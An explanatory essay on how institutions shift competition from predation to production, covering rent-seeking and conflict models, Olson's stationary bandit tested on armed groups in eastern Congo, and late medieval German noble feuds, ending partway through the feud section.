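# Institutions That Turn Competition from Predation to Production

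## Why taking can pay better than producing

People and organisations can compete for income through production, which means making things and trading them, or through predation, which means taking what others have made. Predation includes robbery and fraud, but also less obvious gains from exploiting someone's vulnerable position. Most societies contain both, in proportions that vary widely. Institutions, meaning a society's rules and whoever enforces them, strongly influence those proportions because they affect how much a person can expect to earn each way. A way of acting that earns more than the alternatives under the present rules tends to spread, because other people copy it and those who already practise it grow and survive.

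In 1906, the economist Vilfredo Pareto distinguished between effort that goes into producing goods and effort that goes into appropriating other people's. Standard theory then mostly set appropriation aside by assuming that somebody enforces property rights perfectly and at no cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, regard that as a very strong assumption about any real economy.

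### Enterprise follows the rewards

The American economist William Baumol gave an influential account of how rules steer people towards producing or taking. In *Entrepreneurship*, Baumol (1990) argued that the supply of enterprising people varies between societies, but that what they do with their talent varies much more. He defined entrepreneurs as people who find clever new ways to increase their own wealth, power or prestige, whether or not they make anything useful. Productive enterprise adds to output, as a cheaper industrial process does. Unproductive enterprise moves wealth to the entrepreneur without adding any; his example is a new legal manoeuvre that diverts income to whoever exploits it first. Destructive enterprise leaves less wealth than before, as a baron's war for his neighbour's castle can.

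His evidence is historical. A Roman of honourable rank could draw income from land, lending and public office, while trade fell largely to freedmen, former slaves who carried a stigma for life. Cicero, an honest governor, came home from Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits of office, when by his own account 600,000 a year paid for a life of luxury. In imperial China, the great rewards went to those who passed the civil service examinations, and many officials then recovered the cost of their education from the people they governed. Medieval barons were enterprising too. They adopted the stirrup and the crossbow and rebuilt their wooden castles in stone, largely to take land from one another or to keep it.

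The Romans knew the water mill by the first century BC but made little use of it for several hundred years. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. In Baumol's reading, the rules had changed in the meantime, as towns won protection from arbitrary taxation and confiscation, and the church and then the kings began to restrain the barons' private wars.

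His cases come from other historians' work, some of them disputed, and he claimed only that they "suggest strongly (but hardly 'prove')" that enterprise follows the rules. A rival explanation for the idle Roman mills is that slaves made them unnecessary. He answers that slaves cost money to feed, so an owner who ignored cheap water power was giving up wealth, but he allows that Roman landowners may simply have managed their estates badly. The mill builders also don't fit neatly into the three categories. Cistercian monks were among the keenest builders, which was productive, but after putting up a mill they were known to sue to stop the neighbours from using animal-powered ones, which was unproductive.

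### The effort itself is a loss

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that most of the harm from theft comes from the effort it diverts, rather than from the transfer itself. The thief puts time and tools into stealing, the victim invests in preventing it, and neither investment produces anything.

Tullock's main target was monopoly. Economists had measured the harm from monopoly in the United States by counting the purchases that high prices discourage, and arrived at 0.01 to 0.07 per cent of national product, which seemed absurdly small. They left out the monopolist's profit because they treated it as a transfer from customers to the owner. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) restates his reply with the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of 100 dollars if it first spends 99 on driving out its rivals. The firm goes ahead because it still gains one dollar,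 but 99 of the 100 dollars that economists would count as a transfer have been spent on shutting out competition.

In this literature, a rent is income above what is needed to keep a person or an asset in its present use, and governments often create rents by limiting competition. Anne Krueger independently reached essentially the same theory in 1974 while studying import licences in India and Turkey, and she named the pursuit of such income "rent-seeking". The practice is much older than the term. Two medieval dam operators on the same river sued each other from the later thirteenth century to the start of the fifteenth, until the upstream one could no longer pay the court fees.

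Skaperdas and Vaidya compare estimates of the losses from conflict with those from taxes and trade restrictions. Taxes reduce output by between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of GDP by discouraging work and trade, and trade restrictions cost at most 0.2 per cent. By contrast, one study found that a surge of mafia activity in two regions of southern Italy cut output per head by 16 per cent, and another put the loss from a civil war at about 20 per cent of GDP over ten years. Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that conflict costs far more than the distortions that economics textbooks concentrate on. The evidence for this is strong for places where order is weak. It is less clear for rich and peaceful countries, because the conflict figures come from places that conflict had hit hard, while the tax figures describe a whole working economy. They estimate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost America the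 equivalent of 1.25 to 2 per cent of GDP a year, which is within the range for taxation. Military budgets are an additional cost, at about 2.3 per cent of world output a year.

### Raiders and producers

A small example shows why predation can spread even when it makes everyone poorer. Each producer makes 10 a season. Each predator makes nothing, raids three people whom it meets at random, and takes 5 from every producer among them. Let x be the share of predators in the population. On average 3(1 − x) of a predator's three targets are producers, so a predator earns 15 − 15x. The same raids work out at 3x for each producer, who is left with 10 − 15x. (The sums hold up to x = 2/3, at which point producers have nothing left.)

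Predators earn 5 more than producers whatever the share of predators, x. If one person in a hundred is a predator, predators earn 14.85 and producers 9.85. If half are, predators earn 7.5 and producers 2.5. Even the predators then earn less than the 10 they would have earned in a population of producers, but any producer who switches still gains 5. Average income is 10(1 − x), so it falls as people switch to predation to raise their own incomes.

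Punishment can stop predation, but only if a predator expects to lose more than 5 a season from it. A 10 per cent chance of losing 40 is too little, because the expected loss is only 4. Raising the penalty to 60 makes the expected loss 6, which is enough, at least for people who weigh risks by their averages. But 60 is six seasons' output, more than many people could pay. An enforcer who can collect only one season's output has to catch more than half of all predators.

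If the severe penalty stays but a tenth of the people, such as the ruler's cousins, are exempt from it, the exempt raid and everyone else produces, so x is one-tenth. Predators earn 13.5 and producers 8.5. Raising the penalty from 60 to 600 would change neither number, because it threatens only people whom the smaller penalty already deters. An exemption is worth 5 a season, so everyone without one has a reason to compete for it through flattery, bribes or marriage. The severity of the penalty determines whether predation is profitable for the people it covers, and how many people it covers depends on how impartial the rules are.

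### Fighting over a common pool

In the raiding example, a person is either a predator or a producer, but most real parties do some of both and must also defend themselves. Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice among these activities in 1954, with little influence, and from the late 1980s Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas made such models a standard tool. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* extends the models' term "fighting" to political campaigns and litigation.

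Suppose two parties each have 10 units of effort to divide between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each party's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting. If neither fights, the pool holds 20 and they take 10 each. But if one moves a single unit into fighting while the other stays peaceful, it does all the fighting and takes the whole pool of 19. Peace between them therefore cannot last without some outside restraint.

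The two parties settle where neither gains by changing only its own split between producing and fighting, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Here, each spends 5 on fighting, the pool holds 10, and each takes 5. If one party cut its fighting to 4, the pool would grow to 11, but it would get only four-ninths of that, about 4.9. If it raised its fighting to 6, it would get six-elevenths of a pool of 9, also about 4.9.

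In general, if one party puts F units into fighting and all n parties together put in S, that party's income is (F/S) × (10n − S), or 10nF/S − F. One more unit of fighting adds 10n(S − F)/S² to the first term and takes away 1 through the second. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, and since the parties are alike, S = nF. That gives F = 10(n − 1)/n, and each party ends up with 10/n.

| Parties | Each spends on fighting | Each ends up with | Total effort available | Total output |
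|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Output is 10 in every row because each newcomer adds 10 units of effort and total fighting rises by the same amount. More competitors therefore mean more waste here, whereas in a market they usually mean lower prices and more goods.

*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken 2005) solves the model for groups of any size and compares it with a contest over a fixed prize from outside, such as a government budget. In the fixed-prize contest, the damage is limited because the prize does not shrink while the rivals fight and their other property is not at stake. For a prize of 10, two rivals spend a total of 5 and ten rivals spend a total of 9. This kind of contest describes the competition for exemptions in the raiding example quite well. If a tenth of the population is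 exempt, ten candidates compete for each place, and together they would spend 4.5 on a privilege worth 5.

If parties need a minimum income to survive, the table also shows where such an arrangement breaks down. A party that needs 2 units to live can survive if there are five rivals in all, but not if there are ten. *Anarchy* here means that the parties have no higher authority over them. Hirshleifer's paper *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that anarchy lasts only if incomes stay above such a minimum and extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns.

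The results depend on an assumption about how strongly returns to fighting diminish. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) use a version in which each party's fighting counts in proportion to F raised to a power m, so a smaller m makes fighting less decisive. At m = 1 two parties spend half their effort on fighting, as above; at m = 1/2 they spend a third. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no study that had estimated these functions from data, as economists routinely do for production, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the numbers.

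If one party has 14 units of effort and the other has 6, both still spend 5 on fighting and end up with 5 each. The poorer party has less to lose by neglecting production, so it spends nearly all its effort on fighting. Economists call this the paradox of power, though Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that it need not hold when production is described more realistically.

Differences in skill do more harm. Suppose both parties again have 10 units, but the first can turn each unit of productive effort into 4 units of goods and the second into only 1. The better producer gives up more goods for each unit it puts into fighting, so it fights half as much as its rival and takes a third of the pool, about 8.3. The worse producer takes 16.7, compared with the 10 it would have under secure property. It therefore has good reason to resist any reform that secures property, even if the reform would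 double total output from 25 to 50.

### What property rights and law change in the sums

A property right is a claim that others must respect and somebody will enforce. It lets the owner use a thing, keep what it yields, exclude other people from it, and sell it or give it away. In the raiding example, better property rights lower the haul. Suppose clear titles, branded cattle and decent locks cut it from 5 to 3 a raid. Predators then earn 9 − 9x and producers 10 − 9x, so producing pays better by 1 at every mix of predators and producers, even without punishment. If this protection costs each producer more than 1 a season, predation pays better again.

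In the contest, property rights reduce what can be captured. If they secure four-fifths of what each party makes, fighting falls by four-fifths, from 5 to 1 with two parties and from 9 to 1.8 with ten. In a richer model by Skaperdas and Vaidya, two groups arm themselves over land that yields oil, and arming is again proportional to the share of the land that is insecure. Arming also rises with the price of oil. Over some range of prices, an oil exporter is therefore worse off when the price rises, because the extra arming costs more than the extra revenue.

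Enforcement is impartial when the enforcer applies the same rules to everyone, including rulers. In the raiding example, it removes the exempt tenth, which raises average income from 9 to 10 and ends the competition for privileges. In the contest between two equal parties, if the law fully protects one party's output and leaves the other's open to capture, the protected party spends about 1.7 units on fighting and ends up with 11.1, while the other spends 2.8 and ends up with 4.5. Total output is well above the 10 of the lawless case. But the protected party has more than the 10 it would earn if the law protected both, and the unprotected party has slightly less than the 5 it had with no law. Partial enforcement can therefore make a society richer while giving the protected group a reason to oppose extending protection to everyone.

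The rule of law requires more than impartial enforcement today. Those who govern must themselves act under general rules that are published in advance, applied by independent courts, and changed only by a settled procedure. This gives producers confidence about later seasons. Suppose a producer can spend 10 now on a mill that will bring in 12 next season. If there is a one in five chance that the ruler will seize the mill first, the expected return is only 9.6, so the producer does not build, even though nobody has stolen anything. Baumol reports that, according to some historians, rich subjects in imperial China avoided visible investments because the emperor could confiscate their property when money ran short. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue more generally that a state that depends on the person of its ruler has trouble making lasting promises.

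Courts, peace and secure property do not guarantee that the rules themselves favour production. Courts can faithfully uphold a monopoly, and a society can keep the peace by letting only an elite form organisations, an arrangement called a limited-access order. Secure property also allows positional races, in which rivals legally spend heavily to get ahead of one another.

### What the models leave out

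Both examples count only material gains, but people also fight for other reasons. Baumol concedes that many barons enjoyed fighting for its own sake, and success in combat also brought prestige. The calculation can include honour by giving it a value. If a season of raiding earns a predator admiration worth 2, only a punishment greater than 7 will deter it; if raiding brings disgrace worth 6, no punishment is needed. But the value that decides the outcome then comes from custom, and the model cannot explain where the custom came from or why it might change.

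The models also leave out loyalty. Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat a tribe or a nation in their basic models as one person. Hausken instead lets self-interested members fight both inside their group and for it. When two groups of ten compete for a fixed prize, each member spends 180 times as much on fighting fellow members as on the common fight. Real armies and clans would soon fall apart if their members behaved this way, so loyalty must greatly reduce infighting in real conflicts.

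The simple contest also leaves out bargaining. Real adversaries often settle, because open fighting is destructive and its outcome is uncertain. They still arm themselves, since a party with more guns gets better terms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe conditions under which parties who care a lot about the future are more likely to fight, because a victory now can weaken a rival permanently.

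The largest gap in the raiding example is that it leaves out the enforcer. It treats the chance of punishment as a given, but somebody has to watch for raiders, catch them and punish them, and that person needs an income. California's prison budget for 2023–24 was 14.75 billion dollars, about 65 per cent of what the state spent on higher education. At the worst point of the example, when two-thirds of the people are raiding, predators earn 5 and producers earn nothing. An enforcer who ended all raiding could charge everyone 4 and leave each person with 6, which is more than even the raiders had earned. But the example sets no limit on the charge, so the enforcer could also take 9, leaving each person with 1.

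*The economics of the limited access order* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2015) models the choice between taxing producers and robbing them. Specialists in violence can join an elite that taxes producers at an agreed rate and keeps bandits out, or they can become bandits and take everything within reach. Each does whatever pays better. A sizeable elite forms only if its members gain a good deal by acting together against the bandits. In more productive societies, the elite sets a lower tax rate but more specialists become bandits, and producers do best at a middling level of productivity. These results assume that the specialists are identical and that producers can never take up arms, but the choice itself is real. The economist Mancur Olson had earlier distinguished the stationary bandit, who holds a territory and taxes it, from the roving bandit, who strips it and moves on.

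## Armed groups in eastern Congo: when taxing pays better than plundering

Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that government usually begins when a roving bandit finds that he can earn more by settling down. Economists have since tested the idea in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the state lost control of large areas in the 1990s and armed groups have taxed, protected and robbed villages.

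### From roving to stationary bandit

Olson started from the problem that everyone gains from peace, but a person who helps keep it bears the full burden of helping and receives only a share of the benefit. In a band of fifty or a hundred hunter-gatherers, each family's share is large enough to justify the effort, and such bands usually do keep order by agreement. In a society of a million people, each person's share is about a millionth, and Olson knew of no large society that had obtained order through an agreement among its members.

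Olson found another explanation while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the large army of a bandit known as White Wolf, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson reasoned that where roving bandits compete, whatever one leaves behind the next will take. None has a reason to leave anything, so people produce little and there is little to steal. A bandit who can keep the others out does better by taking only a part. His victims then know what they will keep, so they work and save, and he has more to tax. He also gains by preventing murder, which would leave him fewer people to tax, and by paying for public goods such as roads when they raise taxable output enough to justify the expense. Olson compared such a bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle,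 rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

Olson calls the rancher's motive an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total output so large that its holder loses by damaging that output.

### How much a ruler takes

A stationary bandit protects his subjects to take more from them, and he raises taxes until a further increase would cost him money. McGuire and Olson (1998) analysed this limit in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, first published in 1996.

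Suppose output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. Without taxes, people produce 100. A tax of 40 per cent discourages enough work and investment to cut output to 60, and brings in 24. A tax of 60 per cent also brings in 24, because output falls to 40. A ruler who lives only on taxes will choose a rate of 50 per cent, which brings in the maximum of 25.

Now suppose he also owns farms and businesses that earn a fifth of all after-tax income. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, he collects 25 in tax and earns 5 from his farms and businesses, for a total of 30. If he lowers the rate to 37.5 per cent, he collects slightly less tax, 23.4, but earns 7.8 from his farms and businesses, for a total of 31.25. In general, if the tax rate is t and his share of after-tax income is s, he receives 100(1 − t)[t + s(1 − t)]. For any s up to one half, this is greatest when t = (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s).

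| Ruler's share of market income | Tax rate he chooses | Output | Ruler's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One-fifth | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| One-half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A ruler who earns half of all market income sets no tax for his own benefit, but still taxes to pay for worthwhile public goods. Olson used this logic to make an economic case for democracy. A majority of citizens controls taxes, as an autocrat does, but it also earns much of its living in the market, so it has more to lose from high rates.

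For the same reason, a ruler limits what he builds. If he receives a third of any increase in output, he spends on roads only until the last dollar adds three dollars to national income, though his subjects would gain from any further dollar that added more than one. Small groups behave much worse. Olson reckoned that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. Such a lobby has reason to keep seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what its members gain.

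Selfish rule is less closely tied to poor public goods than the example suggests. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, showed that heavy taxation can shrink the tax base so much that a selfish ruler invests more in public goods than a benevolent one would, to recover some of the loss.

### How long a ruler expects to stay

The argument so far assumes that the ruler expects to stay long enough to collect taxes. Suppose he can either seize a herd of cattle worth 100 or leave it with its owner and collect 10 a year in tax. Sparing the herd pays only if he expects to collect the tax for at least ten years. If he discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, he needs about fourteen years.

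A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, and by repudiating his debts and printing money. In Olson's account, such a king has become a roving bandit again. Fighting has the same effect, because a warlord who cannot tell which villages he will hold has little reason to spare any of them, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere in ten years.

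Promises do not solve the problem, because an autocrat by definition can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them. Succession makes the problem worse. Anyone strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler cannot allow anyone that much power, and nobody knows what will happen when he dies. Olson thought this explained the appeal of hereditary monarchy. A ruler who expects his son to inherit has a reason to look after the country, and an agreed heir makes a war over the throne less likely, even though the king's eldest son is almost never the most talented candidate. Even so, Olson expected autocracies to prosper for only a generation or two. He believed property could be secure for longer only where the law also bound the government, as in England after 1688.

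### Coltan and gold

In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) tested the theory on armed groups in the Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu. He and a team of ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995. Official statistics do not cover rule by armed groups, so the study relies on local people's memories. The surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people to compile its history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then held a day-long meeting to reconcile the accounts.

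Some groups in the region run what amounts to a small state. In September 2017 one of them, Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages. It had an anthem, took a census, collected a monthly tax on each adult, and punished theft and tax evasion. It also taxed business turnover at 10 per cent, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

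The study's main evidence comes from two price rises that had nothing to do with local politics. In 2000, after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, processing firms rushed to buy coltan, an ore that electronics firms need. Its price rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose later and for longer, especially after 2006. The important difference for armed groups is that coltan is harder to hide. A miner can dig about 20 kilograms of it in a day, porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and most of it leaves by air. A day's gold weighs a few grams, and miners often swallow it to carry it to a city.

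The coltan boom first brought fighting. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. But armed groups also settled at the coltan mines. They blocked the roads out, inspected porters' loads, charged a duty proportional to each load, and provided security for the miners. They did this mainly at mines near airstrips, from which the ore could reach the world market. Their presence at the mines took three to six years to fall back to the level elsewhere, although the world price had collapsed within a year.

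When the price of gold rose, armed groups could not effectively tax the output, so they sold work permits at the mines instead. They also settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. There they taxed the food markets and set up administrations to collect the taxes. During the coltan boom, they had dismantled their administrations in the villages linked to coltan mines, presumably because a roadblock at the mine brought in more money for less effort.

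In Olson's theory, a stationary bandit protects production, but the people he rules may not keep much of the gain. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings (a costly investment, since the groom's family pays a bride price) and migration into the village. Welfare was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher under Congolese militias than with no stationary bandit. It was about a third of a standard deviation higher under national army units, which ran their own illegal protection rackets. There was no clear gain under groups that represented foreign ethnic interests.

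Militias might have chosen villages that were about to prosper. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to leave their villages for reasons of national politics. With this comparison, he found a larger gain under militia rule, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and again no gain under the foreign-linked groups he could test.

He attributes the pattern to the groups' aims, arguing that militias and the army care somewhat about the population and outsiders do not. His figures fit this explanation only partly. Households regarded village militias as legitimate in 75 per cent of the periods when they ruled and the army in 69 per cent, but regional militias in only 20 per cent. Yet the gain under militias came from the regional ones, while village militias, which were often too weak to protect anybody, brought no clear benefit. A group's strength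 may have mattered as much as its goodwill. The result for the army is also less settled, because *On the origins of the state* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017), which summarises an earlier draft, reported gains only under popular militias.

### When the army drove out the tax collectors

A higher coltan price is an imperfect test of Olson's argument about time horizons. It makes a mine more valuable to hold but also more tempting to attack, which shortens the time any group can expect to hold it. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, uses a better test, the military operation Kimia II, which shortened the time one group could expect to keep control but left the group intact.

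The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel force, ruled most of Basile, a chiefdom of about 3,100 square kilometres in South Kivu, from 2005 and behaved much like Olson's rancher. It levied a head tax in 94 per cent of its villages and road tolls in 83 per cent, held courts, and charged the average household about 65 dollars a year. Its villages suffered half as many attacks as others. In one district, the village chiefs asked the FDLR's leaders for protection, and the FDLR sent five or six fighters to each village in weekly shifts. Meanwhile, it pillaged villages it did not control.

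In March 2009, about 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 United Nations soldiers moved against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The Congolese government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so conditions in Basile did not determine its timing. The FDLR left without a fight. By 2011 the group had lost 90 per cent of its villages in Basile, but its fighters had only moved into the nearby forest, and the army was spread too thinly to guard the villages it had taken.

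The FDLR then began to rob the people it had once taxed. The yearly chance that it would attack one of these villages rose by 24 percentage points, from a base of 7 per cent. The share of villages with a kidnapping in a given year rose from 6 to 30 per cent, the share with plundering from 8 to 26 per cent, and the share with rape from 4 to 14 per cent. (The paper's introduction swaps the increases for plundering and rape, but its detailed results support the order given here.) The kidnappers mostly wanted porters for the stolen goods. The violence lasted four or five years, until the army had secured the area and the FDLR left for other provinces.

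Meanwhile, yearly tax per village fell from 17,902 to 10,620 dollars, and state officers now collected it, still informally. Even counting what the FDLR stole, the average household lost about 24 dollars a year less to tax and theft than before. We cannot tell from the accounts whether that made up for five years of abductions and rape, but few villagers would probably have agreed to the exchange.

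Henn and colleagues calculated how long the FDLR had to expect to stay in a village to prefer taxing it to pillaging it. An average pillage yielded 5,465 dollars in goods, while taxing a village brought in about 1,490 dollars a month, so taxes matched the value of a pillage after 3.7 months. This calculation assumes that a pillaged village yields no further tax. If pillaging only halved the tax, the period would double to a little over seven months, still much shorter than the four years the FDLR had already spent in Basile. After Kimia II, its fighters could not count on staying even a few months. One villager said that armed men who hold a village only briefly prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

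The details of the attacks mostly point to theft rather than revenge or an attempt to retake the territory. Pillage accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase in attacks. Attacks meant as punishment increased only a little, and attempts at conquest did not increase. The raiders usually came at night, avoided places with soldiers, and used informants to find the richer households. Households with ties to the government or the chief faced no clear extra risk. The researchers also interviewed 22 FDLR members, who described 51 attacks, 42 of them for plunder.

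FDLR attacks increased only in villages where the group could seldom collect anything. Poverty is a more serious rival explanation, since the group had lost most of its income, but poverty alone should have increased attacks everywhere.

This is the best direct evidence for Olson's claim about time horizons, although the original sample included only 18 villages in Basile, and most of the data are recollections gathered by the same research programme that produced the coltan study. However, a new survey in 2022 and a public database of conflict events showed a similar rise. Other armed groups, which Kimia II had not targeted, did not change their behaviour.

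### Buying the rebels out

The Congolese government had earlier tried bargaining. Under the 2003 Sun City peace agreement, the largest rebel coalition in the east and many local militias joined the national army. The FDLR was not a party. Henn and colleagues found that within three years, rebels covered by the deal went from controlling 90 per cent of the affected places to controlling less than 10 per cent. The share of affected villages that suffered violence fell from 30 per cent to below 10. The groups that gave up their tax bases had been compensated, and no wave of pillage followed.

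The agreement's harmful effects appeared later. Few armed groups had existed in the region before it, but many formed afterward, and 132 were active in 2017. Many of them demanded senior army posts, which suggests they had noticed that earlier rebels gained such posts through rebellion. Former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army, and some deserted with their weapons. One of them, Laurent Nkunda, built up a force of about 10,000. Because Rwanda had backed some of the rebels who joined the army, many people in the east came to see the army as a Rwandan instrument.

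The evidence on these harms is weaker than the evidence on Kimia II. It rests on timing and on other scholars' fieldwork, and new rebel groups had other reasons to form in a region coming out of a major war. The two policies also dealt with different groups in different years. Henn and colleagues conclude that force works better where the state can protect the villages afterwards, and that bargaining works better where it can credibly refuse the next group that takes up arms. The Congolese state of the 2000s could do neither. They add that leaving the rebels alone may sometimes be best for the villagers when the state is weak and nobody is contesting the rebels' control, though few politicians could risk looking so weak.

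### Rulers who fear prosperity

The FDLR in Basile mainly wanted income, and Olson's theory predicts its behaviour well. Heads of state may want other things. The economist Tyler Cowen raised two doubts in the Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or something stranger, instead of revenue. And a bandit with a lot to lose may resist liberalisation harder because he fears that a richer and freer society would overthrow him.

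Olson had partly answered the first doubt in 1993. He thought autocrats take so much from their subjects because their appetite for armies, prestige and territory, all of which require revenue, has no natural limit. On this view, Stalin was an extremely effective stationary bandit who found a way to take a larger share of output for his own purposes than any earlier regime had. This reply works for a ruler who wants to be powerful abroad, but not for one who will accept lower output in return for obedience at home. We can't use Olson's theory to predict what such a ruler will do unless we know how much output he would give up.

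Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, built a model around a fear like the one in Cowen's second doubt. The ruler in the earlier example collects 25 a year in tax. A road would cost him 10 and bring in 15 in extra tax before it wears out, a gain of 5. But it would also help his opponents organise, raising his chance of being overthrown by 5 percentage points. If he otherwise expects three more years in office, worth 75, the added risk costs him 3.75, so he builds the road. If he expects eight more years, worth 200, the risk costs him 10, so he doesn't. In this example a longer horizon stops the ruler from building the road, the opposite of what Olson predicted. However, a durable road would also bring in more tax over eight years than over three, and Robinson accepts that either effect may be larger.

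His main example is also from Congo. The country had about 90,000 miles of road at independence, but the network shrank to 6,000 miles under Mobutu, who ruled from 1965 to 1997. Robinson cites scholars of the regime who concluded that Mobutu saw an undeveloped and fragmented society as the key to keeping control. The neglect may have helped later rebels too, since none of the villages that the FDLR ruled could be reached by car. Neither Congo study tests that connection.

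Other dictators owned so much of their countries' economies that Olson's theory would predict careful management. Rafael Trujillo eventually controlled about 85 per cent of the Dominican economy, yet he avoided building roads to rural villages. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy, and during their four decades in power income per head grew by 0.8 per cent a year, the slowest rate in Latin America.

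A defender of Olson can answer that these men may have expected a coup at any moment and been lucky to stay in power. Robinson admits that a ruler's expectations are hard to observe, but he cites historians who found that the Somozas and Haiti's Duvaliers felt secure for long periods. One weakness of his comparison is that he chose well-known failures. Another is that he judged how encompassing a ruler's interest was by what the ruler's family owned, while Olson's autocrat has his stake mainly through taxes. Robinson offers the dictators of South Korea and Taiwan as counterexamples because they owned little, but if taxes are counted, they also had large stakes in growth.

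The two accounts are compatible because they make different assumptions about how secure the ruler is. McGuire explicitly assumes that the king keeps power indefinitely and spends nothing on keeping it. Robinson drops that assumption, but still reaches Olson's result when development does not threaten the ruler. He also predicts that mineral wealth will make rulers worse, because it raises the value of holding power whether or not they promote development. Together, the accounts suggest that a secure bandit will protect the production he can tax, as long as the people who grow rich from it cannot use their wealth to remove him.

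### Why democracies tax more

Olson's case for democracy also seems to conflict with the fact that democracies don't have lower taxes than autocracies. They should if a majority loses more from high taxes than an autocrat does. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared government spending with a democracy index in 162 countries. He estimated that, in a country of average wealth, a complete autocracy would spend about 24.5 per cent of GDP and a complete democracy about 37.5 per cent. The pattern remained when he used tax burdens instead of spending and allowed for income per head.

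Olson gave one reply in his 1993 article, where he warned against concluding that democracies must redistribute less than dictatorships, because small parties and lobbies with narrow interests often decide what democratic governments do. He may well be right, but defending the theory this way means accepting that real democracies are often not ruled by the broad majority in the model.

A better reply is that total spending is the wrong measure. The model predicts that a majority will take less for itself than an autocrat would, but it makes no such simple prediction about spending on schools, hospitals and roads, which a majority may want more of. Dourado's figures do not separate the two kinds of spending.

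Autocracies may also tax little because they cannot tax more. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, notes that political scientists have long stressed the problems of weak states, which lack the power to tax and regulate their economies. Official budgets also omit much of what autocrats and their officers take. Ferdinand Marcos required cement producers in the Philippines to pay him 50 US cents for every bag they sold. The informal taxes that state officers collected in Basile after Kimia II are similarly unlikely to appear in government accounts.

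## German noble feuds and the peace law of 1495

Unlike the FDLR in Basile, a German lord of the fifteenth century had a legal right to plunder and burn his neighbour's villages if he had a claim against the neighbour and gave him notice. Germany belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, whose emperor had no monopoly of violence. Princes, bishops, counts, knights and self-governing towns held their own lordships and settled many of their disputes by feud. Zmora, in *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, quotes the French diplomat Philippe de Commynes, who marvelled that a man with a single servant would defy a whole city, relying on a small castle on a rock and twenty or thirty horsemen. The empire permanently outlawed feuding in 1495, but some nobles kept feuding for another seventy years.

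### How a lawful feud worked

In 1939 the Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued that feuding, which historians had long regarded as robbery, was a legal procedure with its own rules. Most later work starts from his account, despite his support for the Nazis. Sharp (2024), in *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud*, sets out the steps. A lord needed a claim that a court could have heard, for example to the revenue of a toll. Ideally he tried the courts first, though many lords sued and feuded at the same time. He then declared his enmity by letter or herald, preferably three days before the first attack. After that he could plunder and burn the opponent's villages, make them pay tribute, and carry off peasants for ransom, but he was supposed to avoid killing the opponent. The peasants' rents and dues supported the opponent, so ruining the peasants pressured him to negotiate.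 Usually a noble or churchman of high rank then arbitrated a settlement.

French custom was similar. *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages* (Kaminsky, 2002) describes a notice period of forty days and a rule that drew in both sides' relatives to the fourth degree, unless they swore before a lord to stay out. Once the two sides made peace, nobody could sue over anything done within the feud, and the former enemies ate or drank together and returned the letters of challenge. Nobles regarded the right to wage war as a property right that came with a lordship.

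Towns feuded in much the same way. In 1406 the people of Zerbst sent their rivals in Magdeburg a satirical song saying that the women of Zerbst were manlier than Magdeburg's armed men, who would only trample some onion gardens. Magdeburg sent 400 men, who burned every village in their path and took hundreds of cattle (Sharp 2022, *Wars, Feuds, and Enmities*).

### What feuds were for

Volckart (2004), in *The economics of feuding in late medieval Germany*, argues that the threat of a feud helped make promises believable where no state could enforce a contract. Suppose a lord borrows 100 florins and promises to repay 110 in a year. If nobody can make him pay, he gains by keeping the money, so nobody will lend to him. But suppose the lender can start a feud that would cost the borrower 200 florins in lost rents and ransoms, and cost the lender 60 in horsemen's pay, before the borrower gives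 in and repays the 110. The borrower then does better to pay on time, and he has reason to believe the threat because the lender would end up 50 florins better off by feuding than by giving up the debt.

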